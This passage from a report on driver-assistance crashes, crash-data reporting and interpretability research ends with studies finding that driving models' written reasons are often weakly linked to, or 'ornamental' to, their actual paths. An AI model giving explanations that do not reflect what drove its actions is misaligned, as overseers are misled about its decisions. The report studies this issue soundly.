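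The file contained evidence of what the software had detected. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead but had neither braked nor warned McGee. If that is right, the main failure came after detection, in the rules for responding. Without the file, the plaintiffs would have found this much harder to show, and the crash might have looked like another failure to detect an obstacle. Tesla's defence also relied on logged data. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla blamed the crash on him alone.

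In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The jury divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla, but made no technical finding about why the software behaved as it did.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July 2026, the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief asking the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court used $43 million as the compensation, the limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to $129 million. But if $43 million is only Tesla's 33% share, the full compensation is about $130 million, and a limit based on that figure would leave the punitive damages unchanged.

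The plaintiffs answered that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Curley reported that Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), and the appeal was undecided at that time.

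### Xiaomi in Tongling: a timeline from the manufacturer

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. Three people died. Roadworks had closed part of the carriageway and diverted traffic to the other side. Xiaomi's highway driver assistance, a Level 2 system, had been active.

Xiaomi gave the data to the police and published a timeline on 1 April. According to the company, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, steering and braking, and the car hit the barrier one to three seconds after that, at roughly 97 km/h.

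The published times are in whole seconds, which is too coarse to show whether the warning came early enough. At about 30 metres per second, an interval of two to four seconds means the car was between 60 and 120 metres from the barrier when it gave the warning. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 106 metres to stop from 116 km/h. A quick driver might therefore just have stopped within 120 metres, but no driver could have stopped within 60.

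The timeline also does not show when the software first detected the roadworks or what it took them for. Xiaomi said that its automatic emergency braking did not respond to objects such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, but this does not explain the late warning. In the months after the crash, the authorities published no finding on its cause. The public account therefore comes largely from figures that Xiaomi selected, and outsiders had nothing like the security footage in Katy or the recovered file in Florida to check them against.

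### What manufacturers have to report

In 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. For Level 2 systems, they must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved a death, a person taken to hospital, an injured or endangered road user such as a pedestrian, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. At the time of the Ford crashes, companies had one day to report crashes involving any of the first three and five days to report the others. An amendment in June 2025 gave them five days in every case.

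The deadline starts only when the company learns of the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB asked about it. Ford's telemetry did not transmit airbag deployments.

Crash totals are misleading because some manufacturers detect more of their crashes than others. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of all Level 2 reports, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes through telemetry. Based on the NTSB's percentages, the other manufacturers learned of only about a quarter of theirs that way. Tesla's systems may well also crash more often, and its drivers may use them more. The NTSB concludes that Level 2 crashes are probably under-reported.

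A company can also mark parts of a report as confidential business information, which NHTSA receives but removes from the public version. Two crashes in which the Tesla driver died show the effect of these redactions. Electrek matched both to Tesla's filings. On 6 October 2025 a Model 3 stopped in a lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, and a lorry hit it from behind. On 31 October another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup hit it.

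Tesla's reports list the speed as 0 mph and the system's status as "Verified Engaged", according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*. Tesla withheld the description of each crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. The public cannot tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD.

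One possible explanation is phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there. Another is that the driver fell ill or asleep and the car stopped because nobody responded to its alerts. The car's log should distinguish between the two. Phantom braking would probably appear as sudden braking for a detected object, and an unresponsive driver as a series of ignored alerts followed by a gradual stop. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) reports that Tesla told NHTSA it has telemetry from both cars, so the answer may already be in Tesla's data.

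A third report covers a crash in Clute, Texas, in May 2026, which killed the driver of a Model 3. Tesla recorded the driver-assistance system as engaged and the speed as 104 mph. Police had mentioned a possible medical emergency but not the system or the speed. The public version of the report does not rule out that the car reached this speed because the driver was pressing the accelerator, as happened in the Katy crash with FSD engaged, though TechRadar cites Clute as a crash in which the car sped up with driver assistance on.

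In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes from similar filings in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Each match shows that a driver-assistance system was in use, but without the withheld fields it reveals almost nothing about the system's perception.

Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* claims that Tesla redacts the description in 99.9% of its 3,763 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. That total is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's, because even at the record rate of 207 a month, Tesla would have added only about 1,035 reports between January and May 2026, for a total of 3,474. The difference in redaction between Tesla and the other companies is more plausible than the exact figures, since Tesla's filings on the Seminole County, Mesa and Clute crashes all have the same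 fields blacked out.

Tesla can reasonably argue that details of how its software works would help competitors, but that argument is weaker for a version number or a basic account of who hit whom. The Dutch regulator that approved FSD in April 2026 also kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

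### Rules for better recorders

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data investigators need from automated systems, and asked NHTSA to make sure new cars record it. Neither agency did so to the board's satisfaction. NHTSA planned a first step towards adding such data to Part 563 but dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the board closed the old recommendations as "Unacceptable Action" and replaced them.

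In one of two new recommendations, the NTSB asks NHTSA to require telemetry that notifies the manufacturer when a Level 2 car has had a reportable crash. In the other, it asks NHTSA to require event data recorders to log whether the Level 2 system was available and engaged, which alerts it gave and whether it had a fault. In its letters of April 2026, the NTSB requested replies within 90 days.

Other jurisdictions already require more. The European Union has required recorders in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, these recorders must capture the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for 30 seconds before a crash. The technical requirements are in UN Regulation 160, which countries can adopt into their own law. EU law requires the data to be anonymous and restricts its use to accident research, so the data may be less useful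 to a victim's lawyer.

UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 lane-keeping systems to keep a separate log of when they were switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry must be traceable to the software version in use, a detail Tesla withholds from its public crash reports in the United States. China has required event data recorders in new types of passenger car since 2022. Another Chinese standard, in force since January 2026, requires a dedicated recorder for automated driving, but only from Level 3 up, so it would not have covered the Level 2 system in the Tongling crash.

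Under the NTSB's proposal, investigators could tell from the recorded data whether a system was on and whether it warned the driver. They could not have established this for the Fords without Ford's help. But the proposal's minimum list of data includes neither the objects the software detected nor any images, so a recorder that met only the minimum would have kept less about the parked Elantra than Ford's own module did.

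## Tools that show what a driving network relies on, and how they fare in tests

Engineers with a full recording and the original software can rerun a network and watch it miss the same parked car, but the replay doesn't show which part of the image or which learned pattern inside the network caused the error. Heat maps are meant to identify the part of the image, and newer methods are meant to find the pattern.

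Such a tool would make cars safer if it revealed a fault that ordinary testing had missed, engineers fixed the fault, and the car then drove better on new data.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a heat map method for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly its pattern responds in each part of the image. The method has four steps:

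1. Choose an output to explain, such as the raw score *y* for "car".
2. For each cell (*i*, *j*) of each feature map *Aᵏ*, calculate the gradient ∂*y*/∂*Aᵏᵢⱼ*, which is how fast the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all *Z* cells of the map to get one weight per map: *αₖ* = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aᵏᵢⱼ*.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results and replace negative values with zero: *L* = max(0, Σ *αₖAᵏ*).

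The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simple network that averages each feature map and adds up the averages with weights *wₖ*. Its score is

*y* = Σₖ *wₖ* × (average of *Aᵏ* over all cells) = average over all cells of (Σₖ *wₖAᵏ*).

The sum in the last bracket is exactly what each cell contributes to the score, and Grad-CAM's weights are proportional to *wₖ*. Most networks do more calculation between the feature maps and the output, so for them the weights are an approximation that is accurate only for small changes.

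Suppose one feature map responds to tail lights and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to poles and has a weight of −0.25. A cell with a tail light reading of 4 gets a value of 2. A cell with a pole reading of 2 gets −0.5, which the last step turns into 0. The heat map shows the tail light but not the pole that lowered the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with a slower method, which covers patches of the image one at a time and measures how the score changes. The two agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.254 over 2,510 images, where 1 would mean that both ranked the patches in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Three older methods did worse.

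### Explaining an object that was missed

An object detector considers many candidate boxes and scores each one for every type of object, so engineers have to choose which score to explain. For a detected car, they can use the score of its box. A missed car has no box in the output, but engineers can go back to the candidates that fell below the confidence threshold and explain the "car" score of the one closest to the car's real position. They must already know that a car was there, so Grad-CAM can help them analyse a known miss but cannot find unnoticed ones.

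A heat map can show a bright patch over the missed car even when the network came nowhere near recognising it. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until a network was more than 99.99% confident that it showed an airliner. The network's confidence in the dog's breed fell from 40% to about 10⁻²⁰, yet Grad-CAM still located the dog. Heat maps are also usually scaled to their own brightest point, so very weak evidence can look as bright as strong evidence.

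Grad-CAM's last step discards everything that lowered the score, which may be the information engineers most need when a network misses an object. In Philadelphia, for example, the person standing beside the Hyundai Elantra may have made the car harder to recognise. Selvaraju and colleagues' variant of the method reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight regions whose removal would raise the score. Engineers could check the result by replaying the scene without the person.

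But the map may be too coarse to separate the person from the car. In one network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a distant car 30 pixels wide would span only about two cells.

The heat map also covers only the detector. If Ford's camera software recognised the Elantra but a later stage discarded it, the map would show nothing wrong.

### Early tests on steering networks

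Nvidia's PilotNet was an end-to-end network that turned a camera image into a steering command. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version that output a path instead. For *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues made heat maps to show which parts of an image the steering version relied on, without using gradients. They averaged the feature maps in each convolutional layer, enlarged the deepest average to the size of the one before it, and multiplied the two. They repeated this with each earlier layer until the result was as large as the image.

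The maps highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars. On roads without markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the road's edge. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the researchers knew, was not in the training data.

This method uses only the convolutional layers. PilotNet passes their output through three more layers to calculate the steering, and the heat map would look the same if those layers contained random numbers. The map alone therefore cannot show what determined the steering.

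Bojarski and colleagues addressed this with a separate experiment on 200 images. They shifted the highlighted regions and a 30-pixel margin around them sideways, leaving the rest of the image in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions mattered as a group, though the researchers do not report how much of the image the regions and their margins covered. The experiment also cannot show which object within a region mattered.

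Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested whether the image regions highlighted by their steering network affected its predictions. The network's attention layer divides the image into 200 cells and gives each a weight, so that cells with low weights have little influence on the steering. Kim and Canny grouped the heavily weighted cells into blobs, blanked out each blob in turn and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. In two collections of driving video, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no real effect, so most of the regions highlighted in the original map did not explain the steering.

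Even this stricter test can mislead. If a network can steer by either the left or the right lane line, blanking out either one changes little, so both lines appear unimportant even though the network needs one of them. A black patch is also unlike anything on a real road, and may change the steering for that reason alone.

*Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), by contrast, reports that ordinary attention maps for another driving network, ChauffeurNet, were "vague and verbose" and did not make the network more interpretable.

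### Heat maps of networks with random weights

A heat map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so its heat maps should look very different from the originals.

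Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, did not change however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's maps by Guided Backpropagation's to get a sharper picture, failed in the same way.

In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks had learned nothing that would help them recognise a new image. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had determined the answer.

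The researchers point out that an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without training, produces similar pictures. A method that fails these tests might draw a crisp outline around a parked car whether or not the network can recognise cars.

Visual inspection can be misleading for other methods too. Some multiply the gradients by the image, so the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several layers had been randomized. But the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original.

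Selvaraju and colleagues had obtained some of their best results with Guided Grad-CAM. Its correlation with the patch-covering method was 0.261, slightly higher than plain Grad-CAM's. They also showed its maps to 54 online workers, who rated the more accurate of two networks as more reliable even though both had given the same answers. People can evidently trust a map that is of little use for debugging.

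Later work qualified the 2018 results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the correct label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

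A method that fails the original test may therefore still work for some tasks. Passing shows only that a method's maps depend on the network's weights, so the maps may still misrepresent what the network relies on. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* adds that nobody knows what the correct map would look like. The tests are still worth running before using heat maps to debug a car's perception, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts them to object detectors.

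### From places in the image to concepts

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features the network detected there. A bright patch over a woman pushing a bicycle could be due to the wheels, her legs or the way the two overlap.

Engineers can test how a concept, such as a bicycle, affects a network's output by collecting images with and without it. They record the network's activations for both sets and find the direction that best separates them, called a concept vector, *v*. The gradient of an output *y* along that direction, ∇*y* · *v*, estimates how the output would change if the activations moved slightly towards "bicycle". At Tempe, such a test might have shown whether bicycles made the "pedestrian" score fall. But engineers have to think of the concept first, and if most of the bicycle photographs also contain cycle lanes, the vector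 will partly represent cycle lanes.

Another approach is to build named concepts into the network. In *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) designed a network that predicts a human driver's next manoeuvre. It first scores 17 statements, such as that the road ahead is clear, and then predicts the manoeuvre from those scores alone. This makes the explanation part of the calculation, but it limits the network to the concepts on the list.

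Each concept also needs enough examples. Karuppasamy and colleagues labelled 1,568 video clips, but the statement that the car is nearing an intersection with a green light appeared only 15 times across three manoeuvres. To show why their approach is useful, they describe a car whose sensors fail to detect a parked vehicle in a blind spot, and suggest that an interpretable model could show why the system overlooked it. But a network's concepts cannot represent something the sensors never recorded, so the example supports adding a sensor more than it supports interpretability.

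A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without a list. It is a small additional network that takes a set of activations *x*, converts them into feature values *z* and rebuilds the activations from those features:

*z* = the *k* largest values of *Ex*, with all others set to zero
*x̂* = *Dz*

Training adjusts the tables of numbers *E* and *D* to minimize the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. Since only *k* features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recurring pattern. Researchers name a feature, such as "car ahead", after looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

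A feature's name is only a guess, so researchers also set the feature to zero or increase it, rebuild the activations and measure how the network's output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used a related method on models that control robots. It identified internal directions for speed and heading, and used them to change the robots' behaviour without retraining the models.

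### Removing three features from a driving network

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two end-to-end driving networks, GTRS and iPAD. Both networks score a set of possible paths and choose the best. GTRS has separate outputs for criteria such as progress, collisions and traffic lights, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected each criterion. They replaced the value of each of the most promising features with its average and recorded how much the output changed.

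One feature that was active when another car was close ahead also affected the traffic light output. Cars often queue at lights, so the two appear together in the training data, but a network that relies on this association might misjudge a red light when no car is waiting. GTRS scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights, so the benchmark did not reveal the problem. Motzkus and Bernhard did not test whether the association ever leads GTRS to choose a path through a red light. They could do so by erasing the waiting car from images of red lights and comparing the chosen paths.

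GTRS also gives its highest traffic light score when there is no traffic light in the scene. A red light that the network fails to detect could therefore produce the same score, and a heat map has little to highlight when the score comes from detecting nothing. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future networks score violations instead, so that a detected red light produces a strong signal.

In iPAD, removing the rear camera's image made no difference to the features. The network had apparently learned to ignore that camera because the training data did not require it. Engineers could have made this useful discovery without an autoencoder by comparing the planned paths with and without the image.

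The researchers then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero in every scene. They chose one because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two because they were closely correlated with the first. The table compares GTRS before and after this change, both times with the autoencoder installed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | All features | Three features removed |
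|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

Installing the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524, because it rebuilds the activations imperfectly. The fair gain is therefore 0.069, from 0.524 to 0.593.

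The size and cause of this gain are uncertain. Progress fell by 16%, and a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to collide or leave the road. A useful control would be the original network with a simple preference for shorter paths. Another of the researchers' autoencoders, with 1,024 features instead of 256, raised the overall score to 0.552 with no features removed. An autoencoder is only supposed to copy the network's activations, so the score can evidently rise by almost 0.03 without anyone understanding or repairing the network.

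Motzkus and Bernhard do not report what happens if they remove three random features, or whether they chose their three features on different scenes from the ones they used to score the result. They also do not name the pattern that the main feature represents, so they may have improved the network without learning what was wrong with it.

The scores come from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives. They show that the altered network chose better paths by the benchmark's rules, but not that a car would drive more safely with it.

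### Editing the image and the features

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, combined two kinds of intervention on a small, single-camera driving network. They used image-editing software to change one thing in a scene while keeping the car's past motion and route the same. When they changed green traffic lights to red, the network planned a full stop instead of driving on. Adding a stop sign shortened the planned path.

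They then identified the features that had responded most to each edit and amplified them one at a time. If a feature represented a reason to stop, amplifying it should have made the car brake harder. The effect went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in braking. A name based on the images that activate a feature is therefore a poor guide to what the feature does.

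Gagvani and colleagues also trained a small add-on that used the features to correct the network's scores for 50 possible paths. The correction reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the human driver's by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres on an average of 1.40 metres.

Most of this gain did not depend on interpretable features, since the same add-on achieved 80% of it with the network's ordinary activations. Another version, which started from random numbers and learned its own features for the task, reduced the error by 2.86%. The sparse features beat that version by less than a centimetre, and none of the corrections required a person to understand a feature.

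### Copying the past: a shortcut from discovery to repair

A shortcut is a pattern that gives a network the right answers on its training data for the wrong reason. For example, many driving networks receive the car's recent speeds and positions as well as camera images. Because a car's speed usually changes slowly, such a network can do well by planning to continue the car's recent motion.

Suppose the driver starts to brake or pull away in 20 of 1,000 recorded moments. A network that repeats what the driver was already doing will be about right in the other 980, or 98% of the time, without using the camera. But on the road, it would not start braking for a red light.

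Gagvani and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Li and others and by Zhai and others. Simply by leaving out the images, both teams showed that past motion alone is enough for a high score on benchmarks that compare planned paths with recorded ones.

Engineers can check a network for the shortcut by varying the image and the past motion separately. In this invented example, each network plans how far the car will travel in the next five seconds.

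| Past motion | Traffic light | Copying network (m) | Repaired network (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per second | Green | 50 | 50 |
| 10 metres per second | Red | 46 | 20 |
| Stopped | Green | 4 | 20 |
| Stopped | Red | 0 | 0 |

The copying network plans an average of 48 metres when the car has been moving and 2 metres when it has been stopped. Each is 23 metres from the overall average of 25. It plans an average of 27 metres when the light is green and 23 when it is red, each 2 metres from the overall average. The variance due to each input is proportional to the square of these differences, so past motion accounts for 23² / (23² + 2²), or 99%, and the image for 1%. In the repaired network, past motion and the image each account for 49%, and the remaining 2% comes from the way they combine.

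Gagvani and colleagues analyzed their network's internal features in a similar way, using 9,000 images with three routes and two past motions. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance, and its combination with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the route and the past motion. These shares depend partly on which routes and past motions the researchers chose, but they show that the network does use the camera.

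The researchers had designed the network to discourage the shortcut. It receives past motion and route only at the start of the calculation, so it has to combine them with the image before it can plan a path.

Engineers can also repair a network by changing how it is trained. They can withhold the past motion from a random share of examples, which forces the network to use the images, or give more weight to the moments when the driver changed speed. In the example with 1,000 moments, giving each of the 20 changes a weight of 49 would make them together count as much as the other 980. Either repair could cause new errors, such as poor estimates of the car's own speed or unnecessary braking.

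The repaired network should then pass the test with varied images and past motions on scenes outside its training data. It must also be tested while driving, at least in a simulator, because its own plans then determine the past motion it receives. A network that wrongly stays still will receive a record of having been still, which encourages it to keep still. Gagvani and colleagues tested their network only on recorded drives, where this feedback cannot occur, so they could not show whether their design prevents the problem on the road.

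### The cheaper rival: collecting failures

Engineers can often repair a fault without explaining it. They search recorded drives for moments when the software did badly, for example when a human driver had to brake or when camera and radar readings conflicted. They then retrain the network on these scenes, correctly labelled. Motzkus and Bernhard call this expensive and "guided mainly by best guesses".

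An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, unrelated to driving, shows how an explanation can help researchers guess why a network makes mistakes. They trained a network to distinguish photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, but its accuracy on test images was only 82%. Grad-CAM showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the total number of photographs the same, and accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

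The heat maps suggested why the network's accuracy was low, but new training data fixed the problem. Testing had already revealed the low accuracy, and the researchers could also have found its cause by counting mistakes separately for men and women.

The main experiments compare as follows.

| Study | Did it find a fault that testing had missed? | Was the fault repaired? | Did results improve on new data? |
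|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | Only the cause of a known weakness | Yes, with new training photographs | Yes, but not in driving |
| Bojarski and colleagues | No fault reported | No | Not tested |
| Kim and Canny | Misleading regions in the heat map, but no driving fault | They removed the regions from the map, not from the network | Not tested |
| Motzkus and Bernhard | A questionable traffic light association and an unused camera | No, they removed three other features | Better benchmark score, but less progress and no road test |
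| Gagvani and colleagues | No specific fault | They corrected path scores in general | Slightly, on recorded drives |

Collecting failures works best when a fleet is large and the failure is not too rare. If each car drove 150 miles a day, a fleet the size of Waymo's in November 2026 would cover about 670,000 miles daily. It would encounter a difficult scene that occurs once every 100,000 miles about seven times a day, and collect 1,000 examples in five months. Collecting 1,000 examples of a scene that occurs once every 10 million miles would take about 40 years.

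Explanations could be most useful for these very rare scenes. If engineers knew that a person standing beside a parked car made the car harder to detect, they could stage or simulate that scene instead of waiting for it. They could also search old recordings for other scenes that activate the same internal feature.

Engineers can also collect only the failures they notice. If every sensor misses an object and no collision follows, nothing marks the recording as a failure. But if engineers find an internal feature with a suspicious influence, like the "car ahead" feature in GTRS, they can test a situation before anything goes wrong.

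Both kinds of repair can introduce new faults. Waymo's August 2025 software release made its cars worse around school buses, and removing three features from GTRS reduced its collisions but also its progress. Engineers therefore have to repeat their other tests after either kind of repair.

In a fair comparison, two teams would have the same time and budget to find and repair faults planted in a driving network, one using interpretability tools and the other collecting failures. Motzkus and Bernhard compared their altered network with the original, but not with one retrained on additional data. Without such a comparison, a company with a large fleet has good reason to start by collecting failures and to use interpretability tools on those it cannot explain or reproduce.

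## Explanations given while driving: reasons in words and displays for the driver

Engineers study heat maps and internal features after a drive, but some newer driving models generate explanations in words during the drive, such as that the car is slowing because the vehicle ahead is braking. Other systems show the driver what the software has detected. Such explanations could in principle prevent a crash, but only if they are correct and somebody has time to act on them.

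### How a model writes a reason and plans a path

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text and a planned path. Earlier work that paired driving with written reasons includes BDD-X, a 2018 dataset of explanations people wrote for drivers' actions, and LINGO, a model that comments on driving in words, which the British company Wayve introduced in 2023.

Nvidia's Alpamayo is the best documented recent example. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), it works like this:

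1. An image encoder turns each camera image into tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. The language model combines these with the car's recent motion and writes a short reason, one word or part of a word at a time. It chooses each according to the images and the text so far.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in several steps. The result is a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart.

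The action expert can use both the images and the text the model has written. The text can therefore influence the path, but the model can also plan from the images alone.

Nvidia first trained the model to predict paths from recordings of human driving, then trained it on 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a driving decision and its causes. To label a segment, annotators looked for causes in the two seconds before the decision, then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did. Other AI models wrote most of the labels. The labels are plausible reconstructions, since nobody recorded why the driver acted.

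In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produced several outputs and training favoured those with higher scores. One score was another AI model's grade for how well the reason agreed with the label. A second came from a simple rule that checked whether the reason and the path described the same manoeuvre. A third penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path. The table shows how a small version of Alpamayo changed as Nvidia added these scores.

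| Training | Grade for the reason (0 to 5) | Reason matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Plus score for the reason | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Plus score for matching | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Plus score for safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded its driving model only for giving good reasons, the reasons improved but matched the model's path less often. Rewarding the match fixed that but did not reduce close encounters. Those fell substantially only when Nvidia scored safety directly.

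Nvidia also compared Alpamayo with a version trained to plan without writing reasons. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six proposed paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's with reasons and 0.99 metres without them. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% with reasons and 17% without them. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which Nvidia presents as a 25% reduction, but the difference is less than one scenario and well within the margin of error. The model drove a test car through city traffic without human intervention, though Nvidia did not state the distance in its account of the test.

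Writing the reason accounted for 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model took to produce each plan. At 72 mph, a car travels about 2.3 metres in 70 milliseconds, so the delay is a small drawback if the reason is useful.

### Does the path depend on the reason?

A written reason can match the path without having caused it, because the model could have derived both from the same images. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which removing a critical object from the written reason should change the path predictably.

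Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this kind of test on four models, including two versions of Alpamayo. They kept the images the same and edited the model's own reason before it planned the path. For example, they replaced a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the way ahead was clear. Since any change of wording might shift the path slightly, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

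effect of meaning = (path shift after the edit) − (path shift after the paraphrase).

The effect was small compared with that of blanking out the cameras. That is a drastic change, so the comparison does not show that the text had no effect. But *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result from a different test and calls the written reasoning "ornamental". Its researchers inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the model produced nearly identical paths as long as it had either the images or the car's past motion.

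This may be good for safety. If a pedestrian is in plain view, a model is safer when a false sentence about a clear road doesn't change its path. But text that has less effect on the path also explains less about it.

Manalu and colleagues also tested this link by editing the video. They erased the object that a model had named in its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and let the model write a new reason and plan a new path. They prepared 425 such cases across three models. If a pedestrian is erased and the new reason no longer mentions one, but the car still slows, the pedestrian was probably not the only cause. However, the researchers left the car's past motion unchanged, so if the car was already braking for the pedestrian, a model that tends to continue its recent motion might keep braking. Overall, they conclude that the reasons are only weakly linked to the driving.

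*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) found that the reasons Alpamayo 1.5 gives do affect its actions, whereas CausalDriveBench found no measurable influence in the same model. The first result comes from VLADriveBench, a set of tests in the CARLA driving simulator, and the simulator may account for some of the difference. Its artificial images could be harder for a model trained on real video to interpret, making the model rely more on the text, and small changes in steering can add up as the car drives on.

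The studies agree more closely about ORION, another of the four models. VLADriveBench found that ORION's reasons have no causal role. This is consistent with the model's design, because the planner receives a separate internal signal instead of the written text.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes a way to adjust how much a driving model's reasoning text influences its path. A weight of 1 leaves the text's influence unchanged, a lower weight weakens it and a higher weight strengthens it. Choosing the weight to suit the situation improved a model's paths without retraining, so the text must have some influence on them. But the paper also cites a finding that fewer than half of one driving model's reasons match the scene, so more influence is not always better.

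A possible remedy is to train on reasons known to be true. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses a planner with written rules to choose a path, then turns the planner's record of constraints, safety checks and scores into the reason. These reasons describe what determined the path. A network trained on them could still learn to produce the text and the path separately, so it would need the same tests.

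### What fog and noise do to the reason

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at Nvidia, tested the company's own Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving clips. They degraded the whole image, whereas the faithfulness tests change the text or erase an object. They added four levels of random noise and two levels of artificial fog, and made the lighting darker or brighter, then compared each result with the model's output for the clean images.

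The path shifted by 4.1 metres on average when the wording of the reason stayed exactly the same, and by 21.8 metres when it changed. These figures overstate the typical shift because each is the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all 64 points of the path. Dividing by √64, or 8, gives typical distances of 0.5 and 2.7 metres. The researchers' 5-metre threshold for an unsafe shift likewise corresponds to a typical distance of only about 0.6 metres, which is much smaller than the "multi-lane departure" they say it could cause.

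A shift of 2.7 metres still matters because it is most of a lane's width. The researchers therefore asked whether a change in the reason could be used as a warning that the path had shifted.

| Image | Reasons that changed | Unsafe shifts caught | False alarms among small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
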